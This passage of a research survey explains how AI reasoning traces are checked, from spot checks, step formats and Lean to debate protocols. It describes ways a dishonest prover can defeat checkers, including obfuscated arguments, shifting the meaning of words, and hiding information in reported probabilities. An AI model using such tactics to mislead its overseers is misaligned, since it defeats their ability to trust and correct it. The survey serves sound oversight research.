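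An appeal to a second reader can't catch a flaw that the first checker missed. If the prover may defend the step, it could also persuade the second reader to dismiss a valid objection, or fill a gap with an argument that was not in the trace. The second reader should therefore judge the step as the prover originally wrote it.

ARES, a method from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), keeps the uncertainty in each judgment instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no flag. It scores each step by how well it follows from the earlier sound claims, averaged over the possible combinations of claims that could be sound. Suppose step 2 has a 60% chance of being sound, and step 3 follows with probability 0.9 with step 2 as a premise and 0.1 without it. Step 3 then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

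ARES, like the checker in *When the Chain Breaks*, carries both false alarms and real errors over to later steps, and its checks are not local.

### When small checks beat one large check

Someone with a fixed amount of time can either examine an entire argument once or make several small checks. Zhang and colleagues work out when their error bounds favor the small checks. In their model, a person's chance of checking correctly rises with effort and expertise and falls with cognitive load, which is how much they have to read and keep in mind.

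Let c be the chance that the person carries out a check correctly. If the claim is false, each small check exposes the flaw with probability at least εc, so the chance that all n checks pass is at most (1 − εc)^n. For a true claim to pass, the model must answer adequately and the person must check correctly in every round. If a is the chance of an adequate answer, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)^n. Small checks are better than a single large check when both of their bounds meet the targets and the large check's bounds do not.

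In the matrix-product example from Freivalds' test, the targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. A person who multiplies the matrices directly does so correctly 93.8% of the time, so they would accept a false product at most 6.2% of the time, a limit just above the 5% target. With the same total effort, they could run Freivalds' test five times and get each run right about 99.1% of the time. They would then accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time, meeting both targets.

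The small checks meet both targets because each is much easier than the full multiplication. They need to be easier because each of the five must be right at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single large check. Zhang and colleagues assumed the cognitive loads and did not measure them on people. If the load of the full multiplication were half as large, the single check would also meet both targets.

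The example also relies on amplification, because each run of Freivalds' test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The conference schedule with 1,000 requirements lacks this advantage, and it shows that dividing an argument into easy steps is not enough. Even if the organizer carries out 99% of checks correctly, they need over 3,000 random checks to bring the bound on the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. If one misjudged check is enough to reject a good schedule, its chance of passing all of them is less than one in a trillion.

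### Provers that adapt to the checker

All the measured values of s are averages over particular collections of errors, and they depend on who wrote the text. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the other two. Soundness requires a lower limit on s that holds whatever the prover writes, which a high average doesn't guarantee.

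*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what a verifier can learn from examples. In the simplest setting, the examples are random traces labeled with the first faulty step, if there is one. If one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, then by the paper's bound about 1,850 labeled traces are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a candidate that errs on at most 1% of new traces. The number of traces needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

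The verifier's guarantee covers only new traces from the same source as its training examples. If the verifier marks step 12 as wrong, the model will rewrite that step and try again. If the verifier would wrongly accept 1% of the rewrites, the chance that at least one faulty version passes in 100 independent attempts is 63%. The risk may be higher, because the rewrites no longer resemble the training examples and the verifier may wrongly accept more than 1% of them.

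Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a verifier that rejects *every* faulty trace for most problems. If each training problem comes with all of its accepted proofs, and there are only a few, the verifier can still learn from a small number of problems, because any departure from those proofs serves as an example of a faulty trace. But it then learns to reject valid proofs not on the list, and most problems worth giving to an AI system don't come with a complete list of acceptable proofs.

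If a problem has many correct proofs and the verifier is trained on only one random example per problem, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With a million candidates, that means hundreds of thousands of examples instead of about 1,850. To prove this, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible traces into as many blocks as there are candidates and make exactly one block faulty. Each correct example shows only that its own block is safe. A verifier trained on examples from few blocks must still accept at least half of the correct traces, so it has to accept some blocks it has no examples from, and the faulty block may be among them.

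This lower bound describes the worst case, and some kinds of verifier are much easier to learn. Suppose there are n possible axioms and a proof is valid if it uses only axioms from some unknown approved set. There are 2^n candidate sets, but the verifier can accept the axioms that appear in its training examples of correct proofs and reject the rest. It never accepts a faulty proof, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n. The rule works because each step names an axiom from a fixed list, which steps in ordinary English rarely do.

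## Formats that make each step machine-checkable

A step is easier to check when it lists everything it depends on, and easier still when a program can run it. Several formats from 2026 do one or both. They all help locate the faulty step when a check fails. None of them amplifies every flaw, so a few random checks would still probably miss a single bad step in a long trace. Software can add amplification to a completely formal argument, but a machine can already check every step of such an argument.

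### Named premises and separate modules

The loosest of these formats is ordinary prose in which each step names the earlier statements it uses. Ling and colleagues proposed one such format, Natural Program, in 2023. Naming the premises keeps a spot check small, because the verifier knows which statements to read. It doesn't change ε, since a bad step still fails only its own check.

A step can also cite a statement and then assume something stronger. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution had shown that a set S can't contain both a number d and its opposite, −d, but a later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second. This gap is easy to miss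 in a long proof, but putting the exact wording of the earlier result next to the lemma makes it much easier to see.

Their pseudo-formal format puts the two side by side. It divides a proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. Modules may cite each other's conclusions, but not in a circle. An ordinary language model does all the work:

1. It rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything.
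2. It compares the modules with the original proof and rewrites any that don't match.
3. It checks each module in a separate call. It sees only the module, the definitions the module inherits and the statements of the modules it cites, which it assumes are correct.
4. It reads all the error reports, discards trivial objections and gives a verdict.

The process can run several times, and an objection in any run counts against the proof.

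If each part of a module has at most L characters and the modules are nested at most D deep, each check involves at most a constant times L(L + D + 1) characters. This bound doesn't depend on the number of modules, so the checks stay small however long the proof is. But a single bad module fails only its own check, so the format doesn't amplify flaws. The competition solutions that Barkallah and colleagues tested had about 10 modules each, so checking every module is easy.

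In all three tests, the modules gave a better trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms than having the same model read the whole proof. On the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps. On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, one modular run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading. About three quarters of the objections were correct with either method. Research papers were harder, and in 100 papers whose authors had later corrected errors, a smaller model missed roughly 40% of those errors even after eight runs.

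Dividing up the work does not by itself explain the improvement. When the model judged the original steps one at a time while seeing the full solution, it needed about 56 calls to find as many errors as it found in a single reading of the whole solution. It did even worse when it saw only the step and the problem. An ordinary trace is therefore hard to divide into spot checks afterward, because its steps weren't written to stand alone.

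The last call, which sorts the objections, is a problem for sampling. Without it, the modular method did worse than whole-proof reading. But in the Hard2Verify tests this call also goes back over every step of the original solution, which defeats the purpose of sampling 20 modules out of 1,000. The published accuracy is for the full process, and a single module check is less reliable.

### Steps that a program can run

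*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a trace into a small formal language. A model first lists the question's facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace at this stage, because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the trace violates. A second call then turns the trace into steps of four types: COMPUTE, ASSUME, DEDUCE and CONCLUDE.

The egg problem from the earlier section on flaws shows how this works. The facts are that (1) a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, (2) she eats three, (3) she bakes with four, and (4) she sells the rest for $2 each. In a simplified version of the format, a correct solution looks like this:

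| Step | Type | Premises | Claim | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COMPUTE | facts 1, 2 and 3 | left = 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | a program |
| 2 | DEDUCE | step 1, fact 4 | She sells nine eggs. | a language model |
| 3 | COMPUTE | step 2, fact 4 | income = 9 × 2 = 18 | a program |
| 4 | CONCLUDE | step 3 | She earns $18 a day. | a language model |

If step 1 gave the result as 10, the program would compute 9 and reject the step. Steps 2 to 4 could still pass, as on the restaurant bill, so the format shows where the error is but doesn't make it show up in more steps.

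A solution with a wrong plan can still pass these checks. For the flawed solution described earlier, step 1 would read left = 16 × 3 − 3 − 4 = 41, and the program would accept it because the arithmetic is correct. The model that checks the conclusion assumes the earlier claims are valid, so it might accept the answer of $82.

The format does allow some amplification, because it can include constraints that must hold after every step. Suppose a trace records 1,000 purchases from a budget of $5,000, with the total spent and the money left after each one. These two amounts must always add up to $5,000. If the model subtracts purchase 400 wrongly from the money left, the constraint fails at that purchase and at the 600 after it. Checking the constraint at one random purchase then catches the slip about 60% of the time, whereas the same slip in a plain running total makes only one check in 1,000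 fail. But a slip in the last purchase breaks the constraint only once, and a misread price that changes both amounts equally never breaks it, so a prover who wanted to cheat would choose one of those errors.

Zhong and colleagues let the model repair its trace up to five times after a failed check. The table gives results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, a reasoning model that also did the translating and checking.

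| Task | Right answers without checks | With Natural Program | With VeryTrace | Step checks done by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 83% | 83% | 90% | 81% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60% | 68% | 89% | 62–71% |
| Working out family relationships from a story | 36% | 58% | 70% | 3% |

The mathematics result is weak evidence because the test had only 30 problems and the gain was two problems. A program could check almost nothing in the family stories, so the gain there came mostly from the structure and a model's judgments. Another method, in which the model drafts questions to test its own answer, did equally well on those stories. On a separate set of grade-school math solutions, the VeryTrace checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These error rates are high for such short text, and some of the errors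 may come from the translation.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also sends the logical steps to a program. Each step has three parts: the context it uses, an explanation that supplies unstated background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and a conclusion. A language model translates all three into formal logic. The solver Z3 then looks for a situation in which the context and explanation are true but the conclusion is false. If none can exist, the conclusion follows. The solver must also confirm that the context and explanation don't contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

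One example uses invented words. The premises are that Alex is a tumpus, that every tumpus is a jompus, and so on through dumpus and zumpus to yumpus, and that no yumpus is cold. The question is whether Alex is cold. The model wrote that zumpuses are dull "and cannot be cold", although dullness has nothing to do with temperature. It should have continued the chain to yumpus.

If a step fails, the model gets the solver's feedback and tries again. After two failed attempts the system keeps the better one and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed. Averaged over eight sets of problems, the share of unverified steps fell for all seven models tested. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 37% to 19%, and the share of right answers rose from 71% to 78%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 55% of steps were still unverified.

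A correct step can go unverified because its translation is malformed or the solver fails to reach a decision. With 19% of steps unverified, a verifier who treated each one as a failure would pass a trace on 20 random checks only 1.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the translating, so a current model would probably leave fewer steps unverified.

The explanations are also a weak point. A false explanation can make an invalid step follow, and the solver cannot determine that zumpuses can be both dull and cold. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each explanation was acceptable, so a language model still checks the hardest part of the step.

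### Checking equations as the model writes them

A program can check part of a model's work even when the model writes in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) use a program that picks out equations while the model is still writing. It skips definitions and equations to be solved, then computes both sides of each remaining equation. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note with the two values, and the model continues from there. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

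When an equation contains variables, the program tries sample values, which makes an error in that equation easy to detect. Two different polynomials disagree at nearly every value, so almost any sample exposes a false equation between them. For example, (x + 1)² = x² + 1 is true only when x is 0. But this check doesn't spread the error to other equations in the trace, so a verifier who samples equations at random still has to pick the false one to find it.

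On 2,700 symbolic math problems, live checking raised the share of right answers from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Without live checking, 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, contained an equation that the program would have flagged. The rest had errors that equation checks can't detect, such as a misread problem or a correct calculation from a false premise.

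Many right answers contained flagged equations too. Only 38% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, but the program flagged more than half of all its answers. Even if it flagged 72% of the wrong ones, it must also have flagged about two in five of the right ones. Some of these flags may mark slips that the model later corrected. Others may be false alarms, because the program ignores context and can reject an equation that holds under the problem's assumptions. Flagging right answers does little harm in live checking, since the model can just carry on, but it would be a problem for spot checks.

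Elimelech and colleagues compare their goal to "design for testability" in chip manufacturing, where engineers add structures to a chip solely to make defects quick and cheap to detect. Similarly, a model could learn to state intermediate results that a simple program can test, even when it doesn't need them to reach the answer. Checks could then catch more flaws, but the extra statements would amplify those flaws only if they overlapped, so that one mistake contradicted several of them. In the egg problem, adding the line 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 would give a checker a second place to catch a wrong count of leftover eggs.

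### Lean and the statement it proves

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a new checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. At that speed, a verifier can check every step, so sampling and amplification are unnecessary.

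The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid but passed Lean's kernel because of a missing check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

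Lean now comes with four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its rules can never lead to a contradiction. Its developer, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. An error is unlikely to get past several current checkers.

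A more common problem is that Lean can correctly prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural first attempt says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the result. It is worse if the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, because the theorem is then trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

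About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

Comparing a formal statement with the written one can be quick for someone who knows Lean, but not when the formal statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. To understand the formal statement, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. If one of those lines is wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has about a 0.4% chance of finding it.

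According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition on the list described the wrong group, the list would probably miss a group that belongs on it, and the theorem would be false. The proof therefore tests all the definitions at once, but only for mistakes that would make the theorem false. A definition so loose that it covered every group would just make the theorem easier to prove.

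Even when a Lean proof proves the right statement, its argument may not match the one a person reads. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a flawed proof can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That is a worst-case result, and many proofs are easy to translate. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, so the mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to someone checking whether the written reasoning is sound.

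Outside mathematics, Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a premise such as "this clause favors the client" would have to be added as an axiom. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community checklist for new proofs, requires that a proof use only Lean's standard axioms. An argument about a contract could not meet that rule, and a person would still have to judge whether each added axiom is true.

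### Letting software write the encoding

A model that writes in Lean doesn't have to learn to write a PCP. For proofs up to a given size, ordinary software can run the Lean checker as a circuit and encode the value of every gate, as described earlier. If the Lean proof has a flaw, a prover who claims that the checker accepted it must misstate the value of at least one gate, and random checks of the encoding will probably expose this.

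Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, in *zkPi* (2024), built a system of this kind for Lean. It produces a short cryptographic proof that someone has a valid Lean proof of a public statement, without revealing the Lean proof. It can be used to show that a secret program is safe. According to *microlean macrolean*, a project report hosted by MIT, the system relies on hand-designed circuits and supports only part of Lean. For example, it omits quotient types, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as equal. The MIT project instead tried writing a checker in a programming language made for cryptographic proofs. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, in *ZKSMT*, built a similar system for the kind of logic that Z3 handles, so software could in principle encode solver-checked steps too.

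These encodings save the verifier work but add to the prover's. They aren't worthwhile for a typical Lean proof, which takes little time to check directly, but they could be for very large proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If someone with a large computer produced a short proof that the check had succeeded, everyone else could verify the short proof on a laptop. Nobody has shown that current systems can handle a Lean proof that large.

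Encoding also makes flaws harder to locate. When a random check of the encoding fails, the verifier learns that some gate has a false value, but not which line of the argument is wrong. To find the flaw, someone has to run the ordinary checker on the original proof.

### Proofs of which model ran

Other cryptographic proofs check which model was used instead of checking the argument. A customer who pays for a large model online can't tell whether the company secretly used a cheaper one. Standard proofs can show whether it did, but they take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

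*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with spot checks. The company records the numbers the model computes internally and commits to them with a hash tree. The customer then checks a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This works because models that behave differently also tend to have different internal numbers, so a substituted model is likely to fail the check. The company's extra work falls from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, several ways of faking the record failed. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because it rests on these statistical differences.

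Checking the internal numbers can confirm that the record of the stated model's computation is genuine, but it doesn't check the reasoning trace or show whether the argument is right. If the model drops a minus sign, the record is still genuine and every check passes. A proof that the computation is genuine could also confirm that an approved checking model had examined every module of an argument and accepted it. The customer would then know which model did the checking, but would still have to allow for the flaws it misses.

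## Letting a second model choose which step to check

Error amplification spreads a flaw widely enough for random checks to find it, while debate leaves the flaw in one place and relies on a second model to point to it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue opposite sides, and a person decides the winner, ideally by judging one small point.

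### One model writes, the other points

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a protocol for arguments that a person could check step by step with enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes its simplest version:

1. The prover writes out the whole argument. Where a step depends on human judgment, the prover predicts what a person would say.
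2. The opponent names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. A person judges only that step. If the step is right, the prover wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.

Suppose a 1,000-step argument has one flaw. The opponent predicts how the person would judge each step and names the flawed one. The person then judges only that step. The table compares this with random checks, assuming the person never misjudges a step.

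| Method | Human judgments | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of an ordinary trace | 20 | 2% |
| Random checks of an ordinary trace, skipping steps already read | 990 | 99% |
| Random checks in a format where any flaw makes 10% of checks fail | 44 | 99% |
| Debate, if the opponent always finds the flaw | 1 | 100% |
| Debate, if the opponent finds the flaw 10% of the time | 1 | 10% |

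Even a poor opponent does better than 20 random checks of an ordinary trace. The opponent still examines every step, so the total amount of checking doesn't fall, but humans do a smaller share of it. The theorem guarantees that the honest side can win with only slightly more computation than the argument takes, even if the other side has unlimited computing power.

In another version, the prover gives the state of the computation at the halfway point, the opponent picks the half that it says contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 steps to one, and nobody has to write out the whole argument at once.

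Human mistakes do more damage in debate than in random sampling. Suppose a person would wrongly reject one sound step in 1,000. A sound argument of 1,000 steps passes 20 random checks 98% of the time. But it has a 63% chance of containing a step the person would wrongly reject, and an opponent who can predict the person's mistakes will name that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions. Irving has since noted that both UK AISI and Anthropic see systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

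The 2023 protocol allows for disagreement among people. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any with clear methodological flaws. For one study, the prover predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw. If the opponent disputes the prediction, human raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

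The number of ratings needed depends on K, which limits how much the conclusion's probability can shift when the judgments' probabilities do. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of ratings grows with K², but not with the length of the argument if K stays the same. For a chain of 1,000 judgments that must all hold, K can be about 1,000. Even for K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though the Lean version of the proof uses different constants.

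### A flaw that neither model can find

The prover in this protocol has to write every step in a form that a person can judge. But a model may rely on learned shortcuts whose full justification would be far too long to write. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would take a million steps, but the prover can write the first 1,000, let the opponent pick one, and then write only the 1,000 steps that justify it.

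*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dispute over a large software change. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single library call, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can quickly look that up.

But the opponent now has to choose among steps that it may be unable to check itself. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the smaller numbers into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no prime factor of RSA-2048. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false, and the fast test shows that at least one is. To find a false one, the opponent would have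 to make progress on factoring the number, which neither model can do.

An opponent who picks a range at random has at most a 0.2% chance of choosing a false claim. The prover then divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the opponent guesses again. Reaching a single number takes about 200 rounds, so the chance of ending at a factor is negligible.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They doubted that the RSA example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that the fast test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried by human debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an iceberg with an air bubble melts. For every physics question they studied, they could build a dishonest argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

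In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, and repeats the process with that claim in place of the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible false claims to support the false answer easily.

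An opponent who knows that such an argument is wrong can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 29%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

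They conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it is robust enough that only many flaws would make its conclusion wrong. Debate therefore has the same difficulty as random spot checks when the opponent can't find the flaw.

### Estimates instead of accusations

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, no longer requires the second model to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

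1. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims.
2. The second model, the estimator, gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false sub-claims.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

The rounds continue until a sub-claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong. Larger errors are worth more.

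Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and still assign no chance to all ten being true, so it rejects the overall claim without finding the flaw. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, which averages to zero.

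Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably beat, by playing against the prover repeatedly and adjusting its estimates. This takes more computation than the prover uses, and the bound includes a factor of q·2^(3q) for q sub-claims, or about 10 billion for ten of them, so each claim must break into only a few sub-claims. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on a particular one.

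A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim, by giving each of ten true sub-claims a 90% chance and insisting that one is false. The honest prover can show only that each estimate is off by 0.1. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ each round, so small errors in later rounds can outweigh larger losses in earlier ones. The required size of ρ depends on how stable the argument is.

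A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if small chances of error in the sub-claims produce only a small chance of error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. This must hold for every ε and however the changes are correlated.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn this majority, a quarter of the favorable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to fall, so ρ = 4. If a chain of 1,000 steps has one wrong step at a random place, each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ = 1,000.

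Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the protocol may also reject true ones. An honest prover needs only one stable way to break down the claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Stability and robustness

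Stability closely resembles the robustness that single-prover protocols need when human judgment is involved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a conclusion survives any change to a fraction ε of its answers, its ρ is at most about 1/ε. For example, a conclusion that still holds when any 10% of its answers are false has a ρ of at most about 10.

Stability is somewhat less demanding than robustness, because it depends on which answers matter. Suppose a conclusion depends on only one of 1,000 answers. It isn't robust, since one false answer can overturn it. But ρ is only 1, because a checker who can see how the argument fits together will always check that answer.

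Li, Xun and colleagues use this in a simpler protocol. The prover lists its sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a random sub-claim to check, favoring those that matter more. In the drug example, suppose at most half of the studies are favorable, but the prover says that two thirds are. Then at least a quarter of the studies it calls favorable are not, so checking one of them at random catches a lie at least 25% of the time. If the prover says that 50 of 99 studies are favorable, one false answer could change the conclusion, so the opponent objects and wins.

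With d levels of sub-claims, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 independent runs catch it at least 99% of the time. If each claim breaks into 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question.

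The opponent in this protocol doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. It effectively makes random spot checks with the best possible weights. For a chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000 and a 99% chance of catching one flaw takes 4,603 runs, just as with ordinary random checks. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than ρ^d if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. This limit includes judgments that the opponent predicts for itself. The opponent can still spare the person nearly all the work, but only by reading all 1,000 steps itself.

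### Questions to an earlier copy

A debater can also avoid defeat by changing what its words mean. Suppose it claims there are five primes up to 10, because three are at most 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the second count, the debater says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent instead challenges the total, the debater says that "between" excludes 5, so it hasn't counted 5 twice.

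In *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination to prevent this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. This copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't choose its answer to fit the later argument. If it answers that "between" excludes 5, there is only one prime in that range. If it answers that 5 is included, the debater has counted 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

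With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the later messages. Cross-examination can thus partly substitute for a commitment, because it establishes details that the debater never wrote out. In the 2023 protocol, it also lets the verifier check one place in the argument without reading the rest. It doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because an earlier copy of the model can't locate the flaw either.

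A debater can also be evasive, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate includes neither cross-examination nor counterarguments, and UK AISI lists adding both as an open problem.

Even a debater that wins honestly has some freedom in what it tells the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes the version of the 2023 protocol in which the prover states probabilities. The prover can shift each probability slightly without losing, and over many rounds these shifts can convey information about something unrelated to the question. The paper proposes comparing the reported probabilities over several rounds, which limits persistent shifts but gives the verifier more work.

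### What the second model has to be like

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They point out that the 2018 proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true for every kind of question. Their alternative, described earlier, needs only one prover.

Supporters of debate reply that it relativizes, so it still works when the verifier relies on human judgment. It also needs no special encoding, so the prover can write ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues' protocols don't cover their own example of a contract in which every clause must be acceptable. For such arguments, a good opponent may be the only practical alternative to having a person read everything.

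How much the models' relative ability matters depends on the protocol. When the prover writes out every step, an honest opponent that can check each step and predict the person's judgment can defeat a much stronger prover. In recursive debate, the opponent also has to judge claims that no person could check directly, so a weaker opponent is at a serious disadvantage.

Two copies of one model are equally able, but they are likely to miss the same flaws. Different models may also miss the same flaws, as four commercial models apparently did in the proof-checking tests described earlier. If the opponent misses a flaw, the judge can't distinguish the debate from one about a sound argument.

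### How often a second model catches the error

The most direct evidence comes from tests that ask a model to locate an error. As described earlier, GPT-5 identified the first error in 68% of flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems. If an opponent did equally well and the judge recognized 75% of the errors the opponent named, a single challenge would expose about half of the flawed solutions. These solutions were much shorter than 1,000 steps.

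*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model answered and then defended its answer. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed and argued for its view. Neither model had to defend a position it thought was wrong.

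The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. In these pairs, the judge endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic often gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which a program failed. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

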